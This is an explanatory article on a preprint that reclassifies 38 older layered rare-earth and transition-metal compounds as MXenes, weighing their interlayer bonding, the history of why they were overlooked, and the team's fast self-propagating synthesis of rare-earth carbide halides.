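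Chemists' experience of modifying these crystals also favours the older description. In the 1980s, the easiest way to insert a second metal into the lanthanide oxysulfides was to put it in the sulfur layer. The products consisted of sheets of lanthanide oxide alternating with sheets of metal sulfide, so the metal–oxygen slab, which the MXene description would divide in two, stayed intact.

The two sulfide nitrides probably follow the same pattern, with nitrogen in place of oxygen. The title of the 2013 paper behind Hf₂SN₂ refers to the "cross-linking" of hafnium–nitrogen layers by sulfur, so the paper evidently treats sulfur as the link between layers. In the preprint, sulfur is instead the core of the sheet and nitrogen is its outer surface.

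#### Fluorine and chlorine

Y₂CF₂ is the best-studied case, and it shows that the problem also affects compounds that contain carbon. Druffel and colleagues heated yttrium, graphite and yttrium fluoride at 1,240 °C for three days in a sealed tantalum tube and obtained green crystals. The crystals were too small and intergrown for the most direct kind of X-ray measurement, so the group fitted a model to the X-ray pattern of the powder and, independently, used a computer to search about 400 candidate structures for the one with the lowest energy. Both methods gave the same structure.

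In that arrangement, each yttrium atom bonds to three carbon atoms and four fluorine atoms, the same three-plus-four pattern as in the oxysulfides. Each fluorine atom has three yttrium neighbours in its own sheet, 2.408 ångströms away, and a fourth in the next sheet, only slightly further away at 2.447 ångströms. Druffel and colleagues concluded that the attraction between positive and negative ions holds the sheets together.

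When chlorine replaces fluorine, only van der Waals forces hold the sheets together. In Y₂CCl₂, the chlorine atoms are 2.755 ångströms from the yttrium in their own sheet and 4.770 ångströms from the nearest yttrium in the next, which is much too far for a bond.

Druffel and colleagues also calculated that pulling the sheets apart would take 0.90 joules per square metre for the fluoride and 0.14 for the chloride. Graphite, which sticky tape can pull apart, needs 0.34. The chloride should therefore separate more easily than graphite, while the fluoride should take nearly three times as much energy as graphite. But chemists have split calcium nitride, Ca₂N, which needs 1.11 joules per square metre, and Druffel and colleagues thought that Y₂CF₂ might also yield thin flakes, with somewhat more difficulty.

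#### A rough test from the size of the crystal box

The dimensions of the unit cell give a quick indication of the same difference. The cell's width depends on the spacing of atoms within a sheet. Its height divided by the number of sheets is the thickness of one sheet plus one gap. A compound with open gaps should have a large height per sheet relative to the cell's width.

| Compound | Width (Å) | Height per sheet (Å) | Height ÷ width | Gap between surface planes (Å) |
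|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y₂CF₂ | 3.67 | 6.30 | 1.72 | 1.30 |
| Tm₂CF₂ | 3.61 | 6.25 | 1.73 | 1.43 |
| Ho₂CF₂ | 3.64 | 6.32 | 1.74 | 1.44 |
| Zr₂PTe₂ | 3.81 | 9.73 | 2.55 | – |
| Hf₂PTe₂ | 3.79 | 9.71 | 2.56 | – |
| Y₂CBr₂ | 3.74 | 9.75 | 2.61 | – |
| Ho₂CBr₂ | 3.72 | 9.76 | 2.62 | 3.22 |

The figures for Y₂CF₂ come from Druffel and colleagues, and the gap is calculated from the atomic positions they reported. The figures for the tellurides come from Chen and colleagues, whose unit cell contains three sheets. The remaining figures come from Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues.

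The compounds split cleanly into two sets, with ratios near 1.7 and near 2.6. Part of the difference arises because bromine and tellurium atoms are bigger than fluorine atoms, which makes the sheets themselves thicker. The height is 3.44 ångströms greater in Ho₂CBr₂ than in Ho₂CF₂, and the gap accounts for 1.78 ångströms of that, or about half. The ratio alone would therefore be weak evidence, but it agrees with the bond lengths in the yttrium compounds.

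The 1.4-ångström gap is measured between two flat planes drawn through the centres of the fluorine atoms. A fluorine atom in such a crystal is itself well over two ångströms across, so the atoms on one face must sit in the hollows of the opposite face. Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues call this space in Tm₂CF₂ a van der Waals gap between weakly interacting layers, but Druffel and colleagues found ionic bonds across an almost identical space in Y₂CF₂. In the main text of their preprint, Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues cite that paper but don't address the disagreement. They do acknowledge that the layers in the bromides are more weakly bound and would probably be easier to separate.

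#### Two compounds that do come apart

Chen and colleagues peeled both phosphide tellurides with adhesive tape, pressed the flakes onto silicon and measured their height with an atomic force microscope, which scans a surface with a fine tip. Flakes of each compound were two unit cells thick, which is six sheets or about six nanometres. At some edges the height dropped by a single unit cell, or three sheets. The flakes changed visibly when left in air, a weakness they share with many MXenes. Both compounds conduct like metals. Their resistivity at room temperature corresponds to a conductivity between 12,000 and 17,000 siemens per centimetre, not far below the 20,000 that Gogotsi gives for films of Ti₃C₂.

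Zr₂PTe₂ and Hf₂PTe₂ behave physically much like the MXenes that made the family popular, but their compositions are among the most unusual on the list. They contain neither carbon nor nitrogen and have tellurium on the surface.

They also rank near the bottom of the Random Forest classifier's list, at 0.816 and 0.814. Cerium oxysulfide, which has bonds across its supposed gap, shares the top score in the Treasure Chest, 0.988. Nobody trained the classifier to judge whether sheets would separate, so its scores don't show which compounds to try peeling first.

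#### Sorting the list by its gaps

Of the 38 compounds, 14 appear to have an open gap, with no bonds crossing it. They are the nine chlorides and bromides among the carbide and nitride halides, the three phosphide halides and the two phosphide tellurides. The other 24 do not. They are the 16 oxysulfides, the two carbide fluorides, the two sulfide nitrides and, probably, the four thorium and uranium compounds. About 15 of the 38 classifications are inferred from close relatives, not measured bond lengths, so a few could be wrong, but it would take many errors to make the open-gap compounds a majority.

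### MXene, or MXene-like?

Druffel, Lanetti and colleagues (2019) seem to have changed their minds, or been persuaded to, about calling their material a MXene. When they first posted their work in September 2019, they titled it *Synthesis and Electronic Structure of a Crystalline Stack of MXene Sheets*. By November, after revision for a journal, they were calling the stack "3D" and the sheets "MXene-like". The published conclusion includes the sentence "Unlike MXenes, ionic bonds hold layers together."

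They kept the comparison with MXenes because Y₂CF₂ is electrically close to two-dimensional, although it behaves as a three-dimensional crystal when one tries to split it. The electrons that could carry current belong to the yttrium and the carbon, and hardly any of them pass through the double layer of fluorine, so each sheet is almost electrically isolated from its neighbours. "MXene-like" is therefore a fair description. Vithanage, Çakır and Siriwardane (2025) are less careful and call the same compound a "3D Y2CF2 MXene", although an MXene is by most definitions two-dimensional.

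Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues avoid the problem by using a structural definition that requires only that delamination would yield M₂XT₂ sheets, however strongly the sheets are held together. Y₂CF₂ meets this definition. The oxysulfides also meet it if they would split between the oxygen planes, but their bonding gives reason to doubt that they would. If a crystal of Gd₂O₂S broke at the sulfur instead, it would not yield M₂XT₂ sheets.

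The broad usage is more defensible than this suggests. Strong bonds between layers have never prevented chemists from making MXenes. VahidMohammadi and colleagues open their review by noting that two-dimensional materials need not come from crystals held together by van der Waals forces, and MAX phases are proof of this. Some accepted MXenes also have strongly interacting sheets. When chemists strip the bromine from a multilayer MXene, the bare sheets collapse into what the same review calls a 3D structure, with substantial interaction between them, and the material is still called a MXene.

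The comparison with MAX phases is as much an argument against calling these compounds MXenes as for it, though. Ti₃AlC₂ contains sheets of titanium carbide, but chemists call it the parent of an MXene, not an MXene. The oxysulfides also lack a removable layer like its aluminium between their oxygen planes, so separating the sheets there would require breaking the metal–oxygen bonds directly. The fluorides are more likely to be separable. Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues point to earlier work in which chemists pushed MXene sheets apart by replacing the fluorine on them with bromine.

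Johanna Rosen co-wrote both the 2021 review, which has carbon and nitrogen in the core, and the 2026 preprint, which also has sulfur and phosphorus there. The preprint gives a practical reason for the change. Chemists had already tried to put sulfur or phosphorus into MXenes, mostly ones based on titanium, but the new atoms had nearly always ended up on the surface instead of in the core. The Treasure Chest contains 26 compounds with one of those elements in the position that the preprint calls the core, nearly all with rare earths or other large metal atoms. Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues suggest that rare earths may stabilise such sheets. This is a useful lead for the five phosphides with bromine, iodine or tellurium on their surfaces, but it is less persuasive for the oxysulfides, because whether their sulfur is in the "core" depends on which of the two descriptions one uses.

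Other MXene researchers have mostly expressed their views through the names they give their own materials. The Ningbo team extended the word to lanthanides, but the compounds it named contain carbon and chlorine or a similar halogen, and have open gaps. *A Panoramic View of MXenes via an Atomic Coordination‐Based Design Strategy*, by Oyeniran, Chowdhury and colleagues including Naguib and Gogotsi from the 2011 discovery, organises the family by coordination, meaning which atoms surround which. This is similar to the Linköping approach, but applied strictly it would separate the fluorides from the chlorides, since a metal atom has seven close neighbours in Y₂CF₂ and six in Y₂CCl₂. Linköping University's announcement of its paper quotes two of the authors and no outside researcher.

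Oxysulfide chemists once had a similar argument. In 1951 E. D. Eastman and colleagues proposed naming each compound of a metal with oxygen and sulfur after the simpler compound whose structure it shared. J. Flahaut and colleagues objected in 1958 that this rule would give the lanthanum, cerium and praseodymium compounds one name and the other lanthanide compounds another, even though they all had the same structure and similar chemistry. Most chemists now call all of them "oxysulfides". By Flahaut's standard, a name should group compounds that behave alike. "MXene" does this poorly if it covers the whole Treasure Chest, which includes both Gd₂O₂S, an insulator with a band gap of 4.6 to 4.8 electronvolts that is valued for the light it emits, and Zr₂PTe₂, a metal that can be peeled with sticky tape.

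How much the list adds depends heavily on the definition used. *Synthesis of Three Isoelemental MXenes and Their Structure−Property Relationships* (Downes, Shuck and colleagues, 2024) puts the MXene family at nearly 50 members, ignoring surface terminations and random mixtures. By the same method, the 38 compounds contain 34 different combinations of metal and core element, which would enlarge the family by more than half. Only eight of the 34 are carbides or nitrides, and the preprint itself lists two of those, Y₂C and Zr₂C, as already recognised.

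"MXene" seems a reasonable name for the nine carbide and nitride halides with chlorine or bromine on their surfaces. A chemist who doesn't require carbon or nitrogen could add the five phosphides with open gaps. The two fluorides are more accurately called "MXene-like" until somebody separates the sheets, and the oxysulfides are better called simply oxysulfides. The distinction also matters for the 11 compounds the team went on to make, because some have bromine on their surfaces and others have fluorine.

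## Why had nobody called them MXenes?

The word "MXene" did not exist before 2011, so the chemists who made 36 of the preprint's 38 compounds could not have used it. That does not explain why nobody went back to those compounds between 2011 and 2026. Chemists first reported the other two compounds, Hf₂SN₂ in 2013 and Hf₂PTe₂ in 2016, apparently without connecting either to MXenes.

Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues did not investigate the reasons, so any answer is an inference from the dates, titles and vocabulary of the old papers. A convincing explanation should fit the compounds that MXene researchers missed better than it fits the ones they noticed.

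| Possible cause | Compounds it fits | Compounds it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Sulfur, phosphorus or oxygen in the core | 27 | The 11 carbide and nitride halides |
| Nobody first made the compound from a MAX phase | All 38 | None, but the cause weakens once direct synthesis appears in 2023 |
| No familiar MXene had the same surface atoms until 2019–2020 | The 14 with chlorine, bromine, iodine or tellurium | The 16 oxysulfides and two fluorides |
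| Chemists wrote the formula in a different order | The 16 oxysulfides and seven of the carbide and nitride halides | Gd₂CBr₂, Gd₂CCl₂, Gd₂CF₂ and Ho₂CF₂, among others |
| The first report has a German or French title | Seven | About 31 |
| The database entry lacked an experimental tag | Six | About 32 |

The first row accounts for most of the list. Until recently the X in "MXene" meant carbon or nitrogen, so an MXene researcher who came across gadolinium oxysulfide had no reason to call it one. It is harder to explain why the 11 carbide and nitride halides were overlooked, and most of the evidence concerns them.

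### Looking for parents instead of sheets

MXene research itself began with a neglected family of compounds. In a grant abstract from the late 1990s, Michel Barsoum, later one of the discoverers of MXenes, wrote that chemists in the late 1960s had identified the layered carbides now called MAX phases and then ignored them. His group had recently found that they conduct heat and electricity well, survive sudden temperature changes, and can be machined like metals.

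So researchers who wanted a new MXene looked back to MAX phases, seeking a new one to etch. *The 2D Materials Roadmap* (2025) still lists this dependence on available parent compounds as a main limitation of etching. This approach would have been a poor way to find the compounds in the Treasure Chest, because 21 of the 38 contain a lanthanide. Fang and colleagues point out that few MAX phases contain lanthanides and that these metals oxidise easily, which makes etching difficult.

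The surfaces of early MXenes were also different. Hydrofluoric acid left no chlorine on them, so until 2019 nobody had a chlorine-covered MXene to compare with an old chloride. In *Element Replacement Approach by Reaction with Lewis Acidic Molten Salts* (2019), Li, Lu and colleagues heated Ti₃AlC₂ in molten zinc chloride and obtained Ti₃C₂Cl₂, with chlorine on both faces of each sheet. Two other MAX phases, Ti₂AlN and V₂AlC, only exchanged their aluminium for zinc and did not become MXenes. Later that year, *A general Lewis acidic etching route for preparing MXenes* (2019) extended the method, using nine MAX phases and six metal chlorides.

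The timing fits this explanation, since the preprint cites no pre-2019 comparisons between old compounds and MXenes. But unfamiliar surfaces can't be the whole explanation. MXenes had fluorine on their surfaces from the beginning, yet Gd₂CF₂ and Ho₂CF₂ went unmentioned until Druffel and colleagues noticed them in 2019.

### Carbon as a guest

The chemists who made the chlorides and bromides thought about them in almost the opposite way. In *New Materials from High Temperature Synthesis*, John Corbett (1984) of Iowa State University and the Ames Laboratory reviewed more than 40 types of compound discovered since about 1970, all with unusually many bonds between metal atoms. Some contained clusters of six metal atoms. In others the clusters merged into endless chains or flat double layers. Corbett called them "little bits of metal" coated in chlorine, sulfur or another nonmetal.

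Zirconium monochloride, ZrCl, which dates from 1976, is a double-layer compound with atomic planes in the order chlorine, zirconium, zirconium, chlorine. Each hole between the two zirconium planes is surrounded by six metal atoms and can hold one carbon atom. Filling every hole with carbon changes the order to chlorine, zirconium, carbon, zirconium, chlorine, which is a sheet of Zr₂CCl₂.

Corbett regarded the compound as a layered chloride with "interstitial" carbon atoms inside, whereas an MXene chemist would see a layer of zirconium carbide with chlorine on its surfaces. The notation added to the confusion, because X is the halogen and Z is the atom in the middle in Corbett's general formula for these compounds, M₂X₂Z, but X is the atom in the middle in MXene formulas.

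Names and formulas from the time are hard to recognise today. The 1983 paper *Interstitial and intercalation chemistry of the double-metal-layered yttrium monochloride* gives one product as M₀.₂YClC₀.₅, where M is an alkali metal such as lithium. Doubling every number and moving the carbon forward turns this into Y₂CCl₂ with some alkali metal between the sheets. Hwu's 1985 doctoral thesis, *Synthesis and characterization of new reduced scandium chlorides stabilized by interstitial atoms*, treats Sc₂CCl₂ and Sc₂NCl₂ as the last members of a series that starts with separate six-atom clusters. It describes the metal in all of them as fragments of scandium metal.

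The same chemists had already grouped much of the family together. Corbett's 1984 table puts the layered carbide chlorides of scandium, yttrium and zirconium on one line with Ta₂S₂C, which is Ta₂CS₂ in MXene notation. That line also includes zirconium halides with nitrogen or boron in the holes. The Linköping team included boron in its search but listed no such compound. It may have missed one, or the 1984 entry may not have held up, since the title of the Corbett group's 1986 paper on these structures mentions only carbides and nitrides.

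A text search for "MXene" or "Y₂CCl₂" would have missed papers that used older notation. Notation is a weaker explanation for the four gadolinium and holmium compounds in the table, because their original titles give the formula exactly as an MXene chemist would write it today. Anyone who searched for "Gd₂CCl₂" after 2011 could probably have found the 1994 paper, but nobody in the field seems to have had a reason to do so.

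### Languages, journals and tags

Johanna Rosen's explanation is that the literature holds more than researchers know about. She told Linköping University that researchers "sometimes reinvent the wheel" and then learn that the discovery had already been made "in Germany, for example, in the 1970s."

The example doesn't quite fit the Treasure Chest, whose only compound from the 1970s is scandium oxysulfide, which a French group reported in 1978. German laboratories contributed mostly later. Seven of the 38 compounds come from papers published between 1985 and 2007 and co-written by Arndt Simon, of the Max Planck Institute for Solid State Research in Stuttgart, or his colleague Hansjürgen Mattausch.

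Language explains little of the neglect. Six of the compounds were first reported under German titles, but for four of those the journal also printed an English translation. Only Gd₂CF₂, Y₂CBr₂ and the French scandium compound had no English in the title. The Stuttgart group also wrote in English, but mentioned nothing that an MXene researcher would have recognised. In *Two New Yttrium Carbide Boride Iodides*, Oeckler, Mattausch and Simon describe numerous rare-earth halides as "stabilized by interstitial atoms", the same phrase that Hwu used in Iowa.

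The division between research communities seems to have mattered more than the division between languages. Physics Today reported in 2023 that MXenes had caught on slowly outside materials science and chemical engineering. Dmitri Talapin called his Chicago group a "rare example" of non-engineers working on them. Solid-state chemists were best placed to recognise old layered halides as MXenes, but few of them were following MXene research.

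The two groups sometimes published in the same journals. Twelve of the oxysulfides first appeared in the *Journal of the American Chemical Society* in 1958, and the same journal published the first chlorine-covered MXene in 2019. In 1992, volume 183 of the *Journal of Alloys and Compounds* carried English papers on both Nb₂CS₂ and Ho₂CF₂. The preprint counts the niobium compound as rediscovered and the holmium compound as overlooked.

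Missing database tags are the least convincing explanation. They would have hindered only people who were already searching a database, and they affected only six of the compounds. Zr₂CCl₂ and Ta₂CSe₂ also lacked tags, yet MXene researchers noticed them. The preprint cites papers from 2013 and 2015 for the two databases, so a similar search was probably possible a decade earlier.

### The 1986 paper that people did read

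The main evidence that not everyone had forgotten these compounds is a five-page paper from 1986 in *Inorganic Chemistry*. In it, Shiou-Jyh Hwu, Corbett and three colleagues described layered chlorides of scandium, yttrium and zirconium with carbon or nitrogen inside. The preprint credits this paper with five of the Treasure Chest compounds and also Zr₂CCl₂.

Corbett's group had been working towards it for several years. *Intercalation and interstitial derivatives of yttrium monochloride*, a report from the Ames Laboratory, already describes Y₂CCl₂ in 1983, three years before the date the preprint gives. The chemists sealed yttrium, yttrium chloride and carbon in niobium tubing and heated the mixture at 950 °C for one to three weeks. More than 90% of it turned into the intended compound, as black plates. The metal tubing was essential for compounds like these because, according to Corbett,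 fused silica, ordinary heat-resistant ceramics and the platinum metals had all failed as containers.

The 1983 report also describes versions of Y₂CCl₂ with every alkali metal from lithium to caesium between the sheets. Today, inserting ions of this kind is a common first step in separating MXene sheets. In 1983 the resulting compounds were seen as further derivatives of yttrium monochloride, and the report's summary mentions no attempt to separate the layers.

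Chemists had even measured the metallic behaviour that later made MXenes famous. *Photoelectron and extended-Hueckel study of the double-metal-layered zirconium monochloride*, published in 1986, used ultraviolet light and X-rays to knock electrons out of compounds including Zr₂CCl₂ and compared the results with calculations. Both the measurements and the calculations showed that Zr₂CCl₂ was a metal. The paper focused mainly on how the compound's bonds resembled those in carbon-centred clusters.

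Druffel and colleagues based their 2019 synthesis of Y₂CF₂ on the 1986 work, and Talapin's group in Chicago later drew on it too. Talapin's chemists came to MXenes from research on nanoparticle suspensions rather than MAX phases. In 2016 they showed that molten salts could serve as the liquid in these suspensions. They next wondered whether liquid metals could too, chose MXenes as a test material, and then became interested in making MXenes better. Talapin called the 1986 paper the inspiration and told Physics Today, "There's nothing we did that couldn't have been discovered many years ago."

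Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) applied the old recipe to titanium in *Direct synthesis and chemical vapor deposition of 2D carbide and nitride MXenes*. They ground titanium and graphite together, added titanium tetrachloride, sealed the mixture in a quartz tube and heated it to 950 °C, which produced Ti₂CCl₂ within two hours. The compound began to form at around 850 °C, but above 1,000 °C most of the product was ordinary titanium carbide. Even at 950 °C, prolonged heating turned some purified Ti₂CCl₂ into the carbide, so heating it for weeks, as in Iowa, would have been risky. The group then inserted lithium between the sheets, which increased their spacing from 8.70 to 12.54 ångströms, and shook them apart in a liquid.

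In a second method, they replaced graphite with methane and passed it, mixed with titanium tetrachloride vapour, over titanium foil. In this process, called chemical vapour deposition, gases react on a hot surface and leave a solid behind. The sheets grew upright from the foil. As more sheets formed, the layer buckled, bulged and eventually broke off as tiny hollow-centred spheres, exposing fresh metal so the reaction could continue. With nitrogen in place of methane, the same method produced Ti₂NCl₂, a chlorine-covered nitride that nobody had made before.

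The group used the 1986 paper for its synthesis method, not as a list of compounds to investigate. Talapin said they had wanted to study the zirconium and yttrium reactions but chose titanium because titanium MXenes were the most studied, which made the products easier to check. They did make two zirconium compounds, Zr₂CCl₂ and Zr₂CBr₂, by passing methane and a zirconium halide over zirconium foil at 975 °C.

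Wang and colleagues called both Zr₂CCl₂ and Zr₂CBr₂ MXenes. The preprint cites their paper and accordingly lists Zr₂CCl₂ as rediscovered, but it puts Zr₂CBr₂ in the Treasure Chest as unrecognised, which looks like an oversight. Counting the four compounds that the Ningbo team named as MXenes in 2024, at least five of the 38 had already been called MXenes in print. Removing those five would leave 33, the number in the *Science* version, but the Linköping team has not said whether that is why the number changed.

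The 2023 method yielded a product that was at most 60% MXene by weight, and it used titanium tetrachloride, which was so reactive that Di Wang, the paper's first author, remembered it eating into plastic syringes. In December 2025 the group published a version that used tetrachloroethylene, a cheap and stable liquid, and reached 90%. Talapin estimates that the new method costs at least a hundred times less than traditional ones, according to *Research reinvents MXene synthesis*, an announcement from the University of Chicago's Pritzker School of Molecular Engineering.

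That announcement emphasizes Corbett's "forgotten paper", which Talapin says very few people knew about. The university's announcement of the 2023 work, *UChicago scientists discover easy way to make atomically thin metal layers*, does not mention Corbett. A reader who relied on it would have thought the whole approach was new. *The 2D Materials Roadmap* likewise dates the direct route to 2023. Physics Today and the paper reporting the 2023 work both cited the 1986 source, so researchers in the field could have found it.

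### Which old compounds people noticed

Researchers also rediscovered three compounds of niobium and tantalum without a systematic search. Nb₂CS₂ is the closest example of what Rosen described as reinventing the wheel. H. Boller and K. Hiebl reported it in 1992, and Talapin's group made it again in 2020 by a different route, adding sulfur to the surface of an existing niobium MXene. The preprint dates Ta₂CS₂ to 1970 and its rediscovery to 2022. Boller described Ta₂CSe₂ in a 1993 paper on powder metallurgy, and it reappeared in 2025 as a catalyst for producing hydrogen.

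The last two rediscoveries came from a group led by Michael Naguib, first author of the 2011 MXene paper. The title of the 2022 paper calls the sulfur compounds "transition metal carbo-chalcogenides" and presents them as a new family of two-dimensional materials. Even a researcher who knew both the old compounds and MXenes well could therefore choose another name.

Per Persson of Linköping co-wrote the 2022 and 2025 papers and later the preprint, so the Linköping team knew these cases first-hand. Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues begin with such rediscoveries and ask how many more there might be. Their database search thus extended work that had begun with reading.

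All four reclassified compounds, counting Zr₂CCl₂, have carbon in the core and a metal that was already in the MXene family. Nb₂CS₂ differs in this way from Ho₂CF₂, its neighbour in the 1992 volume, because holmium was not an MXene metal. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that researchers recognised old compounds when these resembled the MXenes they were already making. The language, journal and age of the original paper seem to have mattered less.

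This would also explain why most of the list went unnoticed. Only two Treasure Chest compounds, Zr₂CBr₂ and Zr₂NCl₂, have a carbon or nitrogen core surrounded by a metal that had become common in etched MXenes, in both cases zirconium. The Chicago group had noticed Zr₂CBr₂.

### Sleeping beauties

Citation researchers call papers that go unnoticed for years and then suddenly attract attention "sleeping beauties", a term Anthony van Raan used in 2004. He measured how long the sleep lasts, how few citations the paper receives during it, and how many it receives in the four years afterwards. In *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015), he reported that the chance of waking from a deep sleep falls quickly as the sleep gets longer, but that the length matters less for papers that receive a modest number of citations in the meantime. He also looked for application-oriented papers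 among the sleeping beauties of physics, chemistry and engineering, because these could be inventions that the world had received late.

Ke and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science*, replaced van Raan's separate thresholds with a single number, the beauty coefficient. To calculate it, they draw a straight line on a graph of citations per year, from the year of publication to the year with the most citations. For each year up to the peak, they subtract the actual citations from the line's value and divide the difference by that year's citations, or by 1 if there were none. The coefficient is the sum of the results. A paper with no citations in its first ten years and ten in the next would score 45. The 15 highest scores they found were all above 2,000. They also concluded that existing models of how citations accumulate could not predict which papers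 would wake.

Corbett's 1986 paper may well qualify, but nobody has published a beauty coefficient for it or for the other papers behind the Treasure Chest. The idea does not fit the oxysulfides, which phosphor specialists never stopped studying. A compound, like a paper, can be well known in one field and overlooked in another. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) calculated two beauty coefficients for each of about 853,000 papers, one from citations in other papers and one from citations in patents. The two were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.09, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Biomedical papers and patents offer only an analogy for crystal chemistry, but the result shows that late recognition depends on whose attention one measures.

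Research on pairs of papers fits the MXene case better. *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) identified 1,196 pairs that other authors began to cite together only after a long delay. Both papers in such a pair may have had readers all along, even though the connection between them was discovered late. The 1986 chloride paper and the 2011 MXene paper are such a pair, and Wang and colleagues cited both in 2023. Nobody could have made the connection before 2011, so it took at most 12 years, although the older paper was by then 37 years old. That is a fairly short delay by the standards of this research. According to the 2020 study, a ten-year sleep followed by a modest awakening would meet the usual criteria for a sleeping beauty but would perhaps be less noteworthy.

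## What did the team make, and how?

Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues made 17 compounds with the formula M₂CT₂, where M is a rare earth and T is fluorine, chlorine or bromine. Researchers already knew one of them, Y₂CF₂, as a MXene or something close to it. Five more came from the Treasure Chest, and the other 11 were new. The table gives the year each older compound was first reported.

| Metal | With fluorine | With chlorine | With bromine |
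|---|---|---|---|
| Yttrium (Y) | Known MXene, 2019 | Treasure Chest, 1986 | Treasure Chest, 1995 |
| Praseodymium (Pr) | New | – | New |
| Neodymium (Nd) | New | – | New |
| Samarium (Sm) | New | – | New |
| Gadolinium (Gd) | Treasure Chest, 1991 | – | Treasure Chest, 1985 |
| Terbium (Tb) | New | – | New |
| Holmium (Ho) | Treasure Chest, 1992 | – | New |
| Thulium (Tm) | New | – | New |

The preprint's abstract lists gadolinium among the metals in the 11 new compounds, but both gadolinium compounds are in the team's own Treasure Chest, so the 11 contain six metals, not seven. If surface atoms are ignored, as in the 2021 count, the team made only five new MXenes, because Ho₂CF₂ dates from 1992.

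All 17 are carbides with a halogen on the surface. The team remade none of the oxysulfides, phosphides or nitrides on the list, so its experiments don't test whether those compounds behave like MXenes.

### Burning yttrium with Teflon

The recipe for Y₂CF₂ starts with yttrium metal and polytetrafluoroethylene (PTFE), better known as Teflon. PTFE resists almost every chemical. Barsoum and Gogotsi (2022), in *Removing roadblocks and opening new opportunities for MXenes*, show a commercial reactor for acid etching whose whole body is Teflon. Hot yttrium, however, pulls the polymer apart. PTFE is a long chain of CF₂ units, so it already contains carbon and fluorine in the ratio that the product needs:

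4 Y + C₂F₄ → 2 Y₂CF₂

To start the reaction, the team passes a current through a tungsten coil for about five seconds. At 300 to 400 °C, the polymer near the coil breaks down into tetrafluoroethylene, the gas it is made from. At around 660 °C, the gas breaks into reactive fragments, each with one carbon atom and up to three fluorine atoms, which react with the metal. This releases enough heat to set off the neighbouring part of the mixture, so the reaction keeps spreading after the current is off and stops when the ingredients run out. The team measured a temperature of about 1,470 °C (1,740 K). The whole process takes about five minutes, including cooling to room temperature. Druffel and colleagues had heated their ingredients for three days to make the same compound.

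This technique, self-propagating synthesis, is decades older than MXenes, and several of the same researchers had recently used it to make a MAX phase of molybdenum and yttrium. They describe it as new only to MXenes.

Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues calculated that the reaction should reach 1,627 K if all its heat stayed in the products. A real sample loses some heat, so it should stay below that figure, but they measured a temperature more than 100 K above it. Yttrium also combines with fluorine to form yttrium fluoride (YF₃), and this side reaction probably supplied the extra heat. In the first attempts, only about 60% of the product was Y₂CF₂. The team then added more carbon than the equation requires, so more yttrium combined with carbon and less was left to form the fluoride. This raised the share of Y₂CF₂ to about 90%.

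The bromide and the chloride need other sources of halogen.

| Product | Reaction | Calculated maximum | Measured | Phase purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y₂CF₂ | 4 Y + C₂F₄ → 2 Y₂CF₂ | 1,627 K | 1,740 K | About 60%, or 90% with extra carbon |
| Y₂CBr₂ | 4 Y + CBr₄ + C → 2 Y₂CBr₂ | 2,519 K | 2,362 K | About 45% as a pellet, over 85% as loose powder |
| Y₂CCl₂ | 6 Y + C₂Cl₆ + C → 3 Y₂CCl₂ | – | – | "High" |

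Carbon tetrabromide (CBr₄) is much harder to control than PTFE. It melts at 94 °C and breaks down at about 190 °C, so bromine can escape from a hot pellet before it reacts. The team got a purer product by leaving the mixture as loose powder in a graphite-lined crucible with a lid. Hexachloroethane (C₂Cl₆), the chlorine source, turns straight from solid to vapour at about 187 °C and then decomposes in stages into carbon and chlorine gas.

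### Is it faster and cleaner than etching?

Linköping University says that the team made the materials "without external heating in just a few seconds". But the coil does heat them externally, and the few seconds are only the time it is on. The preprint more accurately reports no *sustained* external heating and completion within minutes. Even the five minutes exclude weighing and mixing the ingredients. The process is still very fast compared with the weeks Corbett's group needed for Y₂CCl₂ or the days acid etching can take.

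The university also says that the method needs far fewer hazardous chemicals and less water. Barsoum and Gogotsi write that hydrofluoric acid is cheap but needs special precautions, which raise the cost of acid etching. They name the MAX phase and the large amounts of water for washing the product as the other major costs. Etching in molten salts avoids the acid, but it gives off halide fumes, and washing out the salt still takes a lot of water. Self-propagating synthesis needs no acid, no MAX phase and no water during the reaction.

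It has hazards of its own, though. Carbon tetrabromide and hexachloroethane are toxic, overheated PTFE gives off poisonous gases, and powdered rare-earth metals can catch fire. The preprint's main text gives no figures for the water or chemicals saved and doesn't describe how to remove the impurities. If removing them required washing, some of the saving would be lost, and water may be a poor choice for powders that change in damp air.

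Etching has been scaled up much further. Barsoum and Gogotsi report that 1-gram and 50-gram batches of Ti₃C₂ were essentially identical, and that manufacturers were already producing this one MXene by the kilogram in 2022. A 100-gram batch makes up to 10 litres of ink. Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues call their method scalable, but their main text gives neither a batch size nor a comparison between small and large batches. The method may well scale up, but probably not just by using more of everything, because a larger burning sample would cool more slowly, and the bromide's purity nearly doubled when the team changed only the form of the mixture.

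The two methods also make different materials. Nobody has made these rare-earth compounds by etching, and the Linköping team did not make a titanium MXene by combustion. Doing so could be difficult. When Wang and colleagues made Ti₂CCl₂ in a furnace, most of the product above 1,000 °C was ordinary titanium carbide, and the Linköping reactions run several hundred degrees hotter. A reaction lasting minutes might end before the carbide forms, but that would need testing. For now, the new method is a cleaner way to make rare-earth MXenes and does not replace the acid that manufacturers use for Ti₃C₂.

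### What was in the powder?

The samples vary widely in purity. Y₂CF₂ reached about 90%, but Tm₂CF₂ was only about 54% pure. The rest was thulium carbide (Tm₂C₃) and thulium fluoride (TmF₃). Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues estimated these shares by Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a calculated X-ray pattern for a mixture of crystals until it matches the measured one. The technique identifies the compound well even in an impure sample, because each crystal produces its own set of peaks. But measurements on the whole powder also include the impurities, which make up nearly half of the thulium sample.

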